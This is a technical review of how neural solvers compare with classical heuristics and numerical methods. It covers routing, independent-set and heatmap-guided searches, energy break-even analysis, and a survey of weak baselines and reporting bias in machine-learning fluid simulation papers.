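Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *How Good Is Neural Combinatorial Optimization?*, gave the solvers a fairer test and still found a case where the networks did better. They ran the solvers on 32 instances in parallel and stopped each run once it matched POMO's solution quality. On 10,000 random TSP instances with 50 cities, POMO's basic version took 2.6 seconds and 291 joules, while LKH took 259 seconds and 9,551 joules even with early stopping. POMO was about 100 times faster and used about 33 times less energy, a gap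 too large for batch timing or an overlong run to explain.

With 100 cities the network's advantage was smaller. POMO's stronger version, which solves eight versions of each instance and keeps the best tour, took 88 seconds, used about 25,900 joules and came within 0.13% of the optimum. LKH, run to its normal end, took 314 seconds but used half the energy, about 12,900 joules, and came within 0.005%. Liu and colleagues write that on small instances the network usually needed at most a tenth of the solvers' resources. This is true of the time and energy for 50 cities, but not of the energy for 100.

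Networks train on a million instances that resemble the test instances, while solvers usually run with default settings. To give the established solver, LKH, some of the same preparation, Liu and colleagues used an automatic program to tune it on the training instances. This generally took much less time than training a network. On four test sets with 500 or 1,000 cities, tuning cut LKH's average gap by a factor of at least 40 in three cases and by half in the fourth. The gaps were already so small that few users would notice the improvement, but a company with enough past instances to train a network can also use them to tune its solver.

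Besides speed and route length, Thyssens and colleagues mention another reason to try a network, which is to avoid years of expert work whenever a new kind of routing problem appears. Tests on the CVRP provide little evidence about whether networks can do this, because specialists have worked on that problem for more than 60 years. A fair test would use a problem without a strong specialised solver and count the hours people spend developing each method.

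### One hour per instance: FrontierCO

*FrontierCO* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) made a broader comparison. It tested 16 learned solvers on eight problems: the TSP, the CVRP, two problems on graphs, two on choosing facility sites, one on scheduling and one on connecting points with the tree of lowest total weight. Every solver had one processor core and at most one hour per instance, but the neural solvers also had a GPU, so the hardware favoured them despite the equal time limit.

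Each problem has an "easy" set, which the best solvers now handle well, and a "hard" set of open or very demanding instances. TSP instances have 1,002 to 18,512 cities in the easy set and 10,000 to 10 million in the hard set. Feng and colleagues define the gap so that it cannot exceed 100%, and assign 100% when a solver returns no valid solution. The classical solver in the first row is LKH-3 for the TSP and HGS for the CVRP.

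| Solver | TSP easy | TSP hard | CVRP easy | CVRP hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical solver | 0.03% | 2.89% | 0.11% | 6.74% |
| LEHD | 10.23% | 76.84%* | 1.97% | 100%* |
| DIFUSCO | 4.19% | 69.04%* | – | – |
| SIL | 2.51% | 21.34% | 10.90% | 11.35% |

\* includes at least one instance without a valid solution

LEHD's gap on the TSP thus rose from the published 0.72% to 10% on the easy set and 77% on the hard set. The 77% average includes instances for which LEHD found no tour, so it does not show how much too long its tours typically were. On the largest of these instances, LEHD would have to run its network 10 million times to build a single tour.

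An hour is a long time, and supporters of neural solvers usually promise quick answers rather than perfect ones. Feng and colleagues therefore also ran the TSP solvers in their fast settings on 11 of the easy instances. Three of them show the pattern:

| Cities | LKH-3 | LEHD | DIFUSCO | SIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,002 | 0.70% in 0.2 s | 17.02% in 6 s | 4.25% in 3 s | 0.82% in 27 s |
| 4,461 | 0.76% in 1 s | 16.00% in 81 s | 3.50% in 34 s | 2.64% in 39 s |
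| 18,512 | 1.22% in 5 s | 29.64% in 4,767 s | 30.67% in 266 s | 5.56% in 41 s |

LKH-3 ran faster and found better solutions on all 11 instances, so its advantage doesn't depend on whether the comparison equalizes time or quality, or on how it converts GPU time to CPU time. But these runs each solved a single large instance, so they don't contradict Liu and colleagues' results for thousands of small instances solved in a batch.

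The networks did improve the solvers they were combined with. DIFUSCO uses a network to propose connections and then improves the tour with 2-opt, a simple method that exchanges two connections at a time. On the easy TSP set, 2-opt had a gap of 20.09% without the network and 4.19% with it. For one of the facility problems, a network that guides the exact solver SCIP roughly halved its gap, from 6.50% to 3.22%. But 2-opt and SCIP were weak starting points, since LKH-3 reached 0.03% on the first problem and the commercial solver Gurobi reached 0.00% on the second. Feng and colleagues leave open whether networks would improve strong solvers as much.

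Language-model agents beat the classical solver on two of the 16 problem sets. The agents write a program to solve each problem, then test and revise it over 64 rounds. On the easy set for the graph problem of finding the largest group of points with no direct links between them, an agent's program had a gap of 1.30%, against 1.51% for the solver KaMIS. But the program used the full hour, whereas KaMIS typically took under four minutes. On the hard CVRP set, a program from the agent method FunSearch had a gap of 6.52%, against 6.74% for HGS, and both ran for an hour.

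The CVRP comparison gives both methods equal time, but it covers only ten instances, and the difference between the methods is small compared with the variation between instances. HGS may also be a weak baseline for instances this large, which have 3,000 to 30,000 customers. Its 6.74% gap means that other methods had already found much better solutions. The comparison did not include FILO, an open-source heuristic that Accorsi and Vigo designed for large instances. The winning program is itself a conventional heuristic without a neural network. In their conference slides, Feng and colleagues say that the agents mostly configure existing algorithms and rarely discover new ones.

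### Small budgets or unfamiliar instances?

LEHD's result worsened from 0.72% to 10% because the test instances changed, not because the budget was fairer. The published run took about 200 seconds per instance, and FrontierCO allowed an hour, so LEHD did worse with more time. Luo and colleagues had trained it on random instances with 100 cities, while FrontierCO's easy set contains much larger instances from TSPLib, an old collection that includes real maps and industrial drilling plans. On the hard set, instance size also made time a constraint, since an hour was not enough to finish the largest tours.

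Other experiments changed only one thing at a time. *Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers* (2026) compares networks on several layouts of cities, always with greedy decoding, so each network does the same amount of work per city whatever the layout. Together with Luo and colleagues' own results, it allows a rough separation:

| Network | What stayed the same | What changed | Gap |
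|---|---|---|---|
| LEHD | random instances, 1,000 cities | 1.6 minutes → 7 hours for 128 instances | 3.17% → 0.72% |
| LEHD | 1,000 rounds of rebuilding | random, 1,000 cities → TSPLib, over 1,000 cities | 0.72% → 4.09% |
| Attention Model | greedy decoding | grid-like → clustered cities | 4.3% → 41.4% |
| POMO | greedy decoding, clustered test cities | standard training → training on clusters | 7.0% → 2.6% |

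In the first row, using about 260 times as much compute reduced LEHD's gap to less than a quarter of its original size. In the second row, switching to different instances raised the gap to 4.09%, which more than cancelled that gain. The Attention Model's gap grew almost tenfold with no change in its decoding. Retraining reversed much of the increase for POMO, but its gap on grid-like instances then rose from 0.9% to 3.2%.

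Feng and colleagues mostly used the networks the original researchers had released, and did not retrain their TSP networks on instances like those in the test. This is a reasonable test for someone who wants to download a solver, but it doesn't show how well the same designs would do after training on real maps with thousands of cities. FrontierCO therefore gives the networks plenty of time and hardware but not training suited to the test. *Routing Arena* is better evidence on that point because most of its networks had trained on suitable instances. HGS still won there.

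### When does training pay for itself?

None of the times so far include training. Bdeir and colleagues give the usual justification, which is that a trained network solves new instances very quickly, while a traditional heuristic has to start from scratch each time. Afifi (2026), in *An Amortized Efficiency Threshold for Comparing Neural and Heuristic Solvers*, tested this argument with measured energy. The calculation is the same as for training time: divide the energy D spent on training by the energy saved per instance. If the heuristic uses e_heur per instance and the network e_net, the network breaks even after N instances, where

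N = D / (e_heur − e_net)

Both methods must also find good enough solutions. Afifi's main rule requires a gap below 5% both on average and on at least 95% of the instances.

In the main example, an Attention Model solves CVRP instances with 50 customers on a workstation. Training it took 4.62 million joules, or about 1.3 kilowatt-hours. It then used 6.60 joules per instance, against 40.69 joules for HGS with 10 seconds per instance. The saving is 34.09 joules, so

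N = 4,620,000 / 34.09 ≈ 135,500

A firm solving 1,000 such instances a day would recover the training energy in about four and a half months. If it had to retrain the network more often than every 135,500 instances, it would use more energy than it saved.

But HGS does not need 10 seconds to meet the 5% limit. Afifi also let it stop after only 10 iterations, which took 0.184 joules per instance. Its average gap was then 1.96%, slightly worse than the network's 1.78%, and it still passed the test. The saving becomes

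0.184 − 6.60 ≈ −6.4 joules

The network now uses more energy than HGS on every instance, so solving more instances cannot offset the energy used in training. Whether training should count does not affect this comparison, because the outcome depends on when HGS stops.

The reply that training happens once and serves many instances holds against the 10-second run if there are enough similar instances. On a second machine, the network broke even after only about 23,000 instances, but the power meter there also counted an idle GPU while HGS was running, which inflated HGS's measured energy use. On the workstation, with 100 customers, the network needed about 1.05 million instances to break even in a reduced-precision mode and never broke even at normal precision. On both machines, short HGS runs used less energy than every network that met the 5% limit.

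The result changes if gaps of up to 10% are acceptable. Greedy decoding then qualifies for instances with 100 customers and uses 0.119 joules per instance, compared with 0.407 joules for the suitable HGS setting that uses the least energy. At that rate, the energy saved offsets the energy used in training after about 103 million instances, which the same firm would take more than 280 years to solve.

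Afifi presents the study as an illustration of the method. It covers two sizes of random instances and two related networks, which may not be the best available. With 100 customers, the faster workstation setting took 63 milliseconds per instance and had an average gap of 3.2%. Luo and colleagues ran POMO, with the same eight versions of each instance, on 10,000 instances of that size in about a minute, or 6 milliseconds each. *Deep Policy Dynamic Programming for Vehicle Routing Problems* reports a gap of 1.26% for POMO on such instances. The graphics cards differ, but probably not by a factor of ten. A better implementation could therefore bring the networks' energy use much closer to that of short HGS runs, which used 14 times less energy with 100 customers and 36 times less with 50. Longer training might also improve the gap, but it would raise D. However, Afifi leaves out the energy for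 designing and tuning the networks, and nobody has counted the decades of work behind HGS.

For real deliveries, the computer uses far less energy than the van. A litre of diesel contains about 36 million joules, so a van that burns 10 litres per 100 km uses about 3.6 million joules per kilometre. The 34 joules that the network saves on each instance would move the van about a centimetre. If the routes in one instance add up to 100 km, the network's average gap of 1.78% means almost 2 km of extra driving, which takes more energy than the whole training run. The firm should therefore let HGS run for the full 10 seconds. Approximate routes that take little computation are more useful in planning studies that simulate millions of possible delivery days, where the relevant comparison is between the network and the short HGS run.

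## Graph problems: does the network or the search do the work?

In many learned solvers, a network scores the possible choices, and a conventional search uses the scores to build and improve a solution. If the combination beats a baseline at equal time, the improvement may come from the network, the search or both. One way to find out is to replace the network's output with something trivial, such as random numbers, and keep the search's budget the same. Like the Stockfish developers' test of their new evaluation, this experiment changes only one part. Researchers have run it mainly on the maximum independent set and travelling salesman problems.

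### A problem with five nodes

A graph is a set of nodes with edges joining some pairs of them. An *independent set* is a group of nodes with no edge between any two of them, and the *maximum independent set* problem is to find the largest such group. If the nodes are jobs and an edge joins any two jobs that need the same machine, the solution is the largest set of jobs that can run at once.

In a graph with nodes A to E and edges A–B, B–C, B–D and D–E, the set {A, C, E} is independent. No independent set is larger, because besides C it can contain at most one of A and B and at most one of D and E.

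A *greedy algorithm* adds one node at a time, deletes that node's neighbours and never reverses a choice. If it starts with B, it deletes A, C and D and ends with {B, E}. The degree-based version always takes the node with the fewest remaining neighbours, so it starts with A, C or E and finds three nodes.

A network can score each node by how likely it is to belong to the largest set. With scores of 0.9 for A, 0.8 for C, 0.6 for E, 0.4 for D and 0.2 for B, taking the highest score first also gives {A, C, E}. On large graphs some scores are wrong, so a search has to correct them. A tree search keeps a queue of unfinished sets and extends them in several ways, starting with high-scoring nodes. A local search swaps nodes in a finished set, for example by removing B from {B, E} and adding A and C.

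Good solvers also use *reduction* rules, which shrink the graph before the search begins. One rule is that a node with a single neighbour can always go into the set, since replacing the neighbour with it never makes the set smaller. Repeating this rule solves the five-node graph without any scores or search.

### Random values in place of the network

In 2018, Li, Chen and Koltun published an influential tree search guided by a neural network. *What's Wrong with Deep Learning in Tree Search for Combinatorial Optimization* (Böther, Kißig and colleagues, 2022) tested the original code and a new version written from scratch. For each unfinished set, the network produces 32 different lists of scores, and the search follows each list until two of its choices conflict. Both programs can also use the reduction rules and local search of KaMIS, the leading conventional solver for this problem.

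The hardest test used 500 graphs from a collection called SATLIB, with 1,209 to 1,347 nodes each. The network had trained on graphs of the same family. With 30 seconds per graph, the new version gave these results:

| Version | Graphs with any solution | Mean set size |
|---|---|---|
| Network and plain tree search | 2 | 340.50 |
| + better management of the queue | 211 | 356.93 |
| + reduction | 500 | 419.61 |
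| + local search | 500 | 426.37 |
| Same, with random values for the network | 500 | 426.48 |

Random values did as well as the trained network, and with them the search reached its best solution slightly sooner (5.6 seconds on average, against 6.2). Nearly all the improvement came from the added routines, reduction and local search. Without them, the original code found no solution for these graphs, whether Böther and colleagues used the published network or trained a new one. Adding them brought the result to 426.39, close to the 426 that Li and colleagues had reported.

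The network's scores did contain some information. On one type of random graph with 700 to 800 nodes, the plain tree search found solutions for 80 of 100 graphs with the network and 19 with random values. But reduction solved all 100 optimally in about half a second each, so the network wasn't needed. On one set of graphs from Reddit discussions, even the plain search found solutions for more graphs with random values (475 of 500) than with the network (406).

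The same test favoured another learned solver, Learning What to Defer, which trains by trial and error and adds several nodes at each step. Its sets became noticeably smaller when Böther and colleagues randomised its network. The solver used neither reduction nor local search, and on a set of standard benchmark graphs it took an average of 4 seconds to find its best solution, compared with 121 seconds for KaMIS. However, a user does not know in advance when a solver will have found its best solution.

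*Geometric Algorithms for Neural Combinatorial Optimization with Constraints* (2025) tests UCOM2, a solver for problems with constraints, by setting its network's output to zero. The results were nearly identical to those of one standard version of UCOM2, so the paper classes UCOM2 as a non-learning method.

### A physics-inspired network against a greedy algorithm

A second dispute began with a weak baseline. Schuetz, Brubaker and Katzgraber (2021), in *Combinatorial Optimization with Physics-Inspired Graph Neural Networks*, used a network to assign each node i a number xᵢ between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the network to minimise

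H = −Σ xᵢ + P × Σ xᵢxⱼ

where the second sum runs over all edges. The first term rewards large sets, and the second adds a penalty P for each edge inside the set. With P = 2, the set {A, C, E} in the five-node graph has H = −3 and {B, E} has H = −2. Selecting all five nodes gives −5 + 2 × 4 = 3. After training, the program rounds each number to 0 or 1. The network trains on the very graph it has to solve, so training is itself the search, and its cost recurs with every graph.

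Schuetz and colleagues wrote that their method "performs on par or outperforms existing solvers" and scales to millions of variables. For independent sets, they compared it with the Boppana–Halldórsson algorithm, whose running time grew roughly as n^2.9 on graphs of up to 500 nodes.

Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi (2022), in *Modern graph neural networks do worse than classical greedy algorithms*, ran the degree-based greedy algorithm on the same kind of random graphs, where every node has three or five neighbours. With five neighbours, the greedy algorithm's sets were 6% larger than the network's. At a million nodes, its running time on a MacBook Pro was less than one ten-thousandth of the network's published time. The greedy algorithm's time grew as n^1.15 and the network's as n^1.7. Copying times from another machine is poor practice by the standards of Barr and colleagues, but no plausible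 difference in hardware would explain a factor of 10,000.

Schuetz and colleagues answered in *Reply to: Modern graph neural networks do worse than classical greedy algorithms* (2023). They had originally used the simplest network design, and switching to another standard design, with P = 10 instead of 2, gave larger sets. On graphs with three neighbours per node, the improved network reached about 94.7% of a theoretical upper limit, the same as the greedy algorithm. With five neighbours, a small difference remained. They also found that much of the running time had come from an inefficient check for edges inside the set. With a simpler check, total time grew only as n^0.8.

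The reply shows that the critics had compared the greedy algorithm with a version of the network that was easy to improve. But the improved network only matches a very simple algorithm. Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi cite 98.4% of the limit for simulated annealing, a search that sometimes accepts a worse solution to escape a dead end. On a graph of 100,000 nodes with three neighbours each, 94.7% of the limit is about 43,100 nodes and 98.4% is about 44,800.

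Slower growth also doesn't guarantee a shorter running time. Suppose the repaired network were only 100 times slower than the greedy algorithm at a million nodes. With exponents of 0.8 for the network and 1.15 for the greedy algorithm, their running times would be equal only on a graph 100^(1/0.35), or about 500,000, times larger, which is about 500 billion nodes. The exponent of 0.8 cannot hold that far anyway, because reading n nodes takes time at least proportional to n.

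Schuetz and colleagues objected that sparse graphs, with few edges per node, suit greedy algorithms. They had also tested the maximum cut problem, in which the goal is to divide the nodes into two groups with as many edges as possible between them. On standard instances, including dense ones, the network typically came within about 1% of the best results. In *Reply to: Inability of a graph neural network heuristic* (2023), which answers a similar criticism by Stefan Boettcher, they again said that such networks can beat greedy algorithms on dense graphs. Later evidence counts against a general advantage on dense graphs. In *Binarizing Physics-Inspired GNNs for Combinatorial Optimization* (2025), Krutský, Šír and colleagues found that these networks' performance "systematically plummets" as graphs become denser, and proposed changes to the method.

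### Newer networks for independent sets

Wu, Zhao and Arora (2025), in *Unrealized Expectations*, repeated the comparison with more recent methods and varied both the size and the density of the graphs. KaMIS and the greedy algorithm had one CPU thread and up to 24 hours. The learned methods had A100 GPUs, with up to 96 hours for training, and they trained on 4,000 graphs, usually of the same type as the test graphs. The learned methods and the greedy algorithm each kept the best of 20 attempts. On random graphs with 1,000 nodes and an average of 30 neighbours, the mean set sizes were:

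| Method | Alone | With added local search |
|---|---|---|
| KaMIS | 163.75 | already included |
| iSCO (GPU search without training) | 163.50 | 163.50 |
| Learning What to Defer | 158.38 | 158.62 |
| Degree-based greedy | 151.00 | 152.75 |
| LTFT | 150.00 | 151.38 |
| DIFUSCO | 143.75 | 150.62 |

LTFT uses its network to add one node at a time. On most of the denser random graphs, it chose a node with the fewest remaining neighbours in over 85% of steps. It had learned approximately the greedy algorithm's rule, which explains why LTFT and the greedy algorithm have such similar results. DIFUSCO gained most from local search, but the greedy algorithm with the same local search still found larger sets. iSCO's strong result suggests that GPUs are useful for this problem even without a trained network.

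Wu and colleagues set resource limits rather than equal running times, so their study doesn't refute the claim that Learning What to Defer finds good sets quickly. On small, sparse random graphs, Learning What to Defer came within 1% of KaMIS.

Some recent claims of speed still depend on a comparison with an exact solver. *Dual-GNN Multilevel Coarsening for Maximum Independent Set* (Chen and Li, 2026) uses two networks to merge groups of nodes and then searches the smaller graph. On graphs with 500 nodes, this method found sets averaging 19.20 nodes in 3.41 seconds, while an exact solver found sets averaging 19.30 nodes in 643.57 seconds. The exact solver took about 189 times as long, but its time includes proving that its sets are optimal. To judge the networks' contribution, a reader needs to know how quickly a good heuristic reaches an average of 19.20 and how well the same search performs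 when a simple rule merges the nodes.

### Edge scores for the travelling salesman problem

In routing, the network's output is often a *heatmap*, a table with a score for every pair of cities that says how likely the best tour is to connect them directly. Several research groups fed such scores to a form of Monte Carlo tree search. Unlike AlphaZero's search, it starts with a complete tour and repeatedly replaces a few connections. It prefers connections from city i to city j with a high value of

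Zᵢⱼ = Wᵢⱼ / Ωᵢ + α × √(ln(M + 1) / (Qᵢⱼ + 1))

Wᵢⱼ starts at 100 times the network's score and rises when the connection helps shorten the tour. Ωᵢ is the average weight of the connections at city i, Qᵢⱼ counts how often the search has chosen this connection, and M counts all choices so far. α sets how strongly the second term favours connections the search has rarely tried. The search can therefore replace the network's scores with results from its own trials, and with enough time it may depend little on the network.

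Xia, Yang and colleagues (2024), in the position paper *Rethinking Post-Hoc Search-Based Neural Approaches*, replaced the network with a formula they called SoftDist:

score(i, j) = e^(−dᵢⱼ/τ) / Σₖ e^(−dᵢₖ/τ)

Here dᵢⱼ is the distance between cities i and j, and τ is a single number tuned on practice instances. For 500 cities in a square with sides of length 1, the best τ was 0.0066. A city 0.02 away then scores about 4.5 times as high as one 0.03 away. Computing all the scores takes less than a hundredth of a second.

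The first two columns of gaps below come from Xia and colleagues. The third comes from *Beyond the Heatmap* (2024), which tunes the search separately for each source of scores, using practice instances. All the gaps are for 500 cities, and the times cover searching the whole test set.

| Source of scores | Default settings, 1.67 min | UTSP's settings, 0.68 min | Separately tuned, 1.67 min |
|---|---|---|---|
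| DIFUSCO (network) | 0.51% | 0.90% | 0.33% |
| Att-GCN (network) | 1.64% | 1.02% | 0.69% |
| UTSP (network) | 3.41% | 1.09% | 0.90% |
| SoftDist (formula) | 1.44% | 1.03% | 0.43% |
| No information | – | 1.06% | 0.66% |
| Nearest-neighbour frequencies | – | – | 0.50% |

With the default settings, SoftDist beat every network except DIFUSCO. With the settings from the UTSP paper, the search did almost as well and took less than half the time when every connection had the same score. Even with equal scores, the search still used distance, because it measured the length of every tour and could take its candidate connections from each city's neighbours.

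Search settings can affect results far more than the choice of network. *Beyond the Heatmap* reports gaps ranging from 4.86% to 91.31% for one network's scores on 10,000 cities, depending only on the search settings. A comparison that tunes the search for one source of scores but uses the defaults for another therefore provides little evidence about which scores are better.

In *Comment on paper*, Min (2024), one of UTSP's developers, complained that Xia and colleagues had tuned SoftDist's τ but no rival method, and that UTSP's published times included saving and loading the scores while SoftDist's did not. At 1,000 cities and nearly equal time, UTSP had a gap of 1.65% and SoftDist 1.73%. Min was right that SoftDist did not beat every network under all settings. But uniform scores gave 1.85% in the same test, so UTSP's network reduced the gap by only 0.2 percentage points. At 500 cities it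 did not reduce the gap.

The last row of the table comes from counting how often optimal tours connect a city to its nearest neighbour, its second nearest and so on. More than 94% of the connections go to one of the five nearest neighbours. These frequencies come from solved examples, so using them is a very modest form of learning. On 10,000 cities, they gave a gap of 2.13%, compared with 2.36% for DIFUSCO and 3.79% with no information.

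DIFUSCO was still the best source of scores at 500 and 1,000 cities, but only the search times were equal. Producing its scores for the 500-city test took another 3.61 minutes, more than twice as long as the search. Given the same total time, the simpler methods could have searched about three times as long.

None of these combinations came close to LKH-3, the conventional heuristic from the previous section. Xia and colleagues ran it with the same processor, number of threads and search time. Under the default settings, LKH-3's gap was about a fortieth of DIFUSCO's at 500 cities and about a third at 10,000 cities. With more search time, LKH-3's relative advantage grew at 500 and 1,000 cities.

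### Where the network's advice helps

The clearest measurements of a network's contribution come from *HeatACO* (Lin, Mei and Zhang, 2026), which used an ant colony search. In this method, many simulated ants build tours at random, and connections in good tours become more likely in later rounds. The versions with and without the network, DIFUSCO, had the same settings, hardware and number of rounds. Local search could improve each tour with 2-opt or the stronger 3-opt, which exchanges up to three connections at a time.

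| Local search | 1,000 cities, no network | 1,000 cities, network | 10,000 cities, no network | 10,000 cities, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.73% | 1.07% | 38.32% | 9.20% |
| 2-opt | 0.42% | 0.20% | 1.19% | 1.49% |
| 3-opt | 0.06% | 0.04% | 0.41% | 0.81% |

The network helped a great deal when the search was weak, which fits the FrontierCO result that DIFUSCO's network greatly improved plain 2-opt. Local search without the network recovered most of the same improvements, and at 10,000 cities, using the network as well made the tours longer. The choice of search also matters a lot. The ant colony with 2-opt and no network reached 0.42% in 9 seconds per instance, whereas Monte Carlo tree search with DIFUSCO's scores took 100 seconds on stronger hardware to reach 0.53%.

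The same number of rounds took longer with DIFUSCO, which needed 5.6 seconds to score 1,000 cities. With 2-opt, the total was 14 seconds, five more than without the network. Att-GCN took only 0.34 seconds on a GPU. Even including that time, using its scores without local search took slightly less time than the plain search and cut the gap from 7.73% to 4.85%. When 2-opt made the search stronger, the scores still helped at equal time, but only slightly. They cut the gap from 0.42% to 0.39% and gave better results on 91 of the 128 instances.

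Researchers are trying to keep the network's advice useful alongside strong local search. *Beyond Static Priors* (2026) describes the same difficulty during training: a full local search changes the tours so much that the model's contribution is lost. Its method trains the network during the search and lets it update its advice as the tour changes. Removing either feature made the results worse at every problem size tested. *TSP with Predictions* (Eliáš, Grandoni and colleagues, 2026) presents algorithms that turn a heatmap into a tour guaranteed to be at most 1 + 2η/OPT times as long as the best one, where η measures the heatmap's error and OPT is the best length. If η is 5% of OPT, the tour is at most 10% too long. This limit is far looser than the gaps searches reach in practice, but it holds for every instance.

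On maximum cut, a learned method has beaten strong conventional solvers when given equal time. *Enabling Population-Based Architectures for Neural Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) gives one minute per instance to every method that can keep improving a solution. On random graphs with 700 to 800 nodes, the learned method PB-NCO cut 24,266 edges on average, against 24,236 for the conventional solver BURER. The margin was only about 0.13%, but it was consistent, with PB-NCO finding the best or joint-best solution on 83% of the instances and BURER on 38%. The one-minute limit does not include training time.

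A network can also change which solutions a search finds. *Terminal Fano 4-fold Hypersurfaces via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a search for rare geometric objects, with runs of 10 million steps. Without the network, but with the random part of the search still in place, the program found few or none of the examples that lie far from all others. A mathematician looking for unusual cases may value these isolated examples more than a larger number of finds.

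## Neural networks against numerical methods for simulating fluids

Researchers can score a delivery route by adding up its distances, or an independent set by counting its nodes, but they have to judge a simulated flow by how close it is to the true flow. Nobody can calculate the true flow exactly, so they use a very fine simulation in its place. Many of them have also used this slow simulation as the baseline for speed, which made their networks' speed advantage look much larger than it was.

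### Grids, time steps and surrogates

A *partial differential equation* relates how a quantity changes over time to how it varies in space. The Navier–Stokes equations, for example, describe how a fluid's velocity and pressure change. For most flows nobody can write the solution as a formula, so a numerical solver divides the space into a grid of cells, stores a few numbers for each cell and updates them in small time steps.

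A finer grid captures smaller eddies and gives a more accurate result, but it takes longer to run because it has more cells and, in common methods, needs shorter time steps. The calculation becomes unstable if the fluid moves much further than one cell per step. Halving the cell width cuts the error of a typical second-order method to about a quarter. In two dimensions, it also gives four times as many cells and twice as many steps, so the running time grows about eightfold. In three dimensions, the running time grows about sixteenfold.

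A *surrogate* is a learned method that replaces the solver. Researchers run the solver many times with different starting conditions or shapes and train a network to reproduce the results. The network can then advance the simulation in one calculation as far as the solver does in hundreds of steps, but it is usually less accurate. The numbers below are invented.

| Method | Running time | Error |
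|---|---|---|
| Solver, 256 × 256 cells | 64 s | 0.1% |
| Solver, 128 × 128 cells | 8 s | 0.4% |
| Solver, 64 × 64 cells | 1 s | 1.6% |
| Surrogate | 0.1 s | 1.6% |

The surrogate is 640 times faster than the simulation that produced its training data, but only 10 times faster than the same solver on a coarser grid that matches the surrogate's error. The first comparison overstates the surrogate's advantage because the coarser grid alone makes the solver 64 times faster.

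### A review of 82 papers

In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, the plasma physicists McGreivy and Hakim (2024) investigated how common such comparisons are. They looked for every paper that used machine learning to solve a fluid-related equation and compared the learned method's speed, or a stand-in such as grid resolution, with that of a standard numerical method. They found 358 candidates by going through the publications of 258 researchers and all papers citing either of two well-known articles. Of the candidates, 82 met their criteria by the closing date of 1 April 2023.

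They left out weather, climate and several other subjects. They also excluded physics-informed neural networks, which usually have to be retrained for each problem, because researchers already knew that these are much slower than standard solvers. In 76 of the 82 papers, the authors claimed that their method outperformed a numerical one. In four they reported that it did worse, and in two the results were similar or mixed.

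McGreivy and Hakim then checked the main claim of each of the 76 papers, usually the one in the abstract, against two rules:

1. Compare the methods at equal accuracy or equal running time.
2. Compare with a numerical method that is efficient for the equation in question.

Sixty papers (79%) broke at least one rule and so used a weak baseline. In the individual ratings, 41 papers broke the first rule and 25 broke the second, and 6 of these broke both. Two more papers were doubtful, and 14 passed. McGreivy and Hakim counted a rule as satisfied when they were unsure, so they may have missed some weak baselines.

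A large claimed speedup was a warning sign. Only three of the 14 papers with fair comparisons stated their main result as a speedup, and those speedups were about 2, 4 and 4 to 5 times. Eleven of the 60 papers with unfair comparisons claimed speedups that reached 1,000 times or more, including one of a million.

The second rule is harder to follow than the first, because the best numerical method depends on the equation, the size of the problem and the smoothness of the flow. For the Poisson equation, which many fluid solvers use to calculate pressure, Hsieh and colleagues compared their network at equal accuracy with a multigrid method, which works on several grids of different fineness in turn. Multigrid is an excellent choice for large problems, but on their 256 × 256 grid the baseline took almost 20 seconds. McGreivy and Hakim needed 12 milliseconds with LU decomposition, a standard way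 to solve a system of linear equations directly.

### Ten results with stronger baselines

McGreivy and Hakim repeated ten of the published comparisons, but with better baselines. Burgers' equation, which appears several times below, is a simplified flow equation that researchers often use for tests.

| Learned method | Problem | Published result | Result with stronger baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
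| Li and colleagues, Fourier neural operator | 2D flow | 1,000× faster | 7× faster |
| Li and colleagues, physics-informed neural operator | 2D flow, viscous | 1,000× faster | 7× faster |
| Bar-Sinai and colleagues | 1D Burgers | 4–8× fewer grid values | 2–4× fewer |
| Kochkov and colleagues | 2D flow | up to 80× faster | slightly slower |
| Lu and colleagues | 1D advection | 24× faster | 10× slower |
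| Wang and colleagues | 1D Burgers | 1,000× faster | 10× slower |
| de Lara and Ferrer | 1D Burgers | 22–75× faster | 4–10× slower |
| Tang and colleagues | 2D Poisson | up to 12× faster | 35–500× slower |
| Hsieh and colleagues | 2D Poisson | 2–3× faster | 1,000× slower |
| Brandstetter and colleagues | 1D Burgers and waves | much faster | 1,000× slower |

The Fourier neural operator is probably the best-known surrogate of this kind. It simulated a flow in 0.005 seconds, compared with 2.2 seconds for the solver on a 256 × 256 grid. McGreivy and Hakim used a solver that stores eight numbers per cell to describe how the flow varies inside it. A 7 × 7 grid was then enough, which reduced the count from about 65,000 numbers to 392. The network was still 7 times faster than this solver, but it ran on a GPU and the solver ran on a laptop's CPU. In the viscous case, the flow was so smooth that nine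 cells were enough.

Kochkov and colleagues followed the first rule, and McGreivy and Hakim recommend their graph of runtime against accuracy as a model. But they chose a weak numerical method as their baseline. A pseudo-spectral solver, which represents the flow as a sum of waves, was more than 80 times faster on a GPU. In a later paper, members of the original team also saw "little potential for accelerating 2D turbulence beyond traditional spectral solvers". Spectral solvers suit smooth flows in simple domains, so this finding does not extend to the air around a car.

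The entry for Tang and colleagues may understate how well the network did. According to the timings in McGreivy and Hakim's supplement, LU decomposition was about 35 to 470 times faster than the multigrid baseline, and the network was up to 12 times faster than that baseline. If the network was 12 times faster throughout, it was still slower than LU decomposition, but only by about 3 to 40 times.

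The stronger baseline beat the network in seven of the ten cases, and the network kept part of its lead in the other three. This split cannot be generalised to all 76 papers, because McGreivy and Hakim mostly chose highly cited work on one- and two-dimensional problems with simple geometry, where efficient specialised methods are easiest to use.

### Results that researchers leave out

McGreivy and Hakim also looked for signs of *reporting bias*, the tendency to publish or emphasise favourable results and leave out the others. Among 400 papers citing Kochkov and colleagues, they found 232 whose abstracts described positive or negative experimental results. Of these abstracts, 220 described only positive results, 12 described both, and none described only negative results.

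Some researchers gave running times for only some of their equations. In three papers, the abstract compared the network with a weaker method than the main text or appendix did. For example, Bezgin and colleagues wrote in their abstract that their learned scheme performed about as well as, or better than, a classical scheme called WENO5-JS. Their tests showed that another classical scheme, WENO5-Z, outperformed both on at least five of six problems.

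A further test used 60 papers on physics-informed neural networks. The researchers had run a standard solver to check their networks' accuracy, so they must have noticed that the solver was faster. Only seven of the papers mentioned relative speed, five of them in the abstract. The other 53 left out a comparison that would have made their method look bad. By contrast, 61 of the 76 papers with a favourable comparison put it in the abstract. This difference is partly a result of the selection, because a paper needed a speed comparison to be among the 76 but not to be among the 60.

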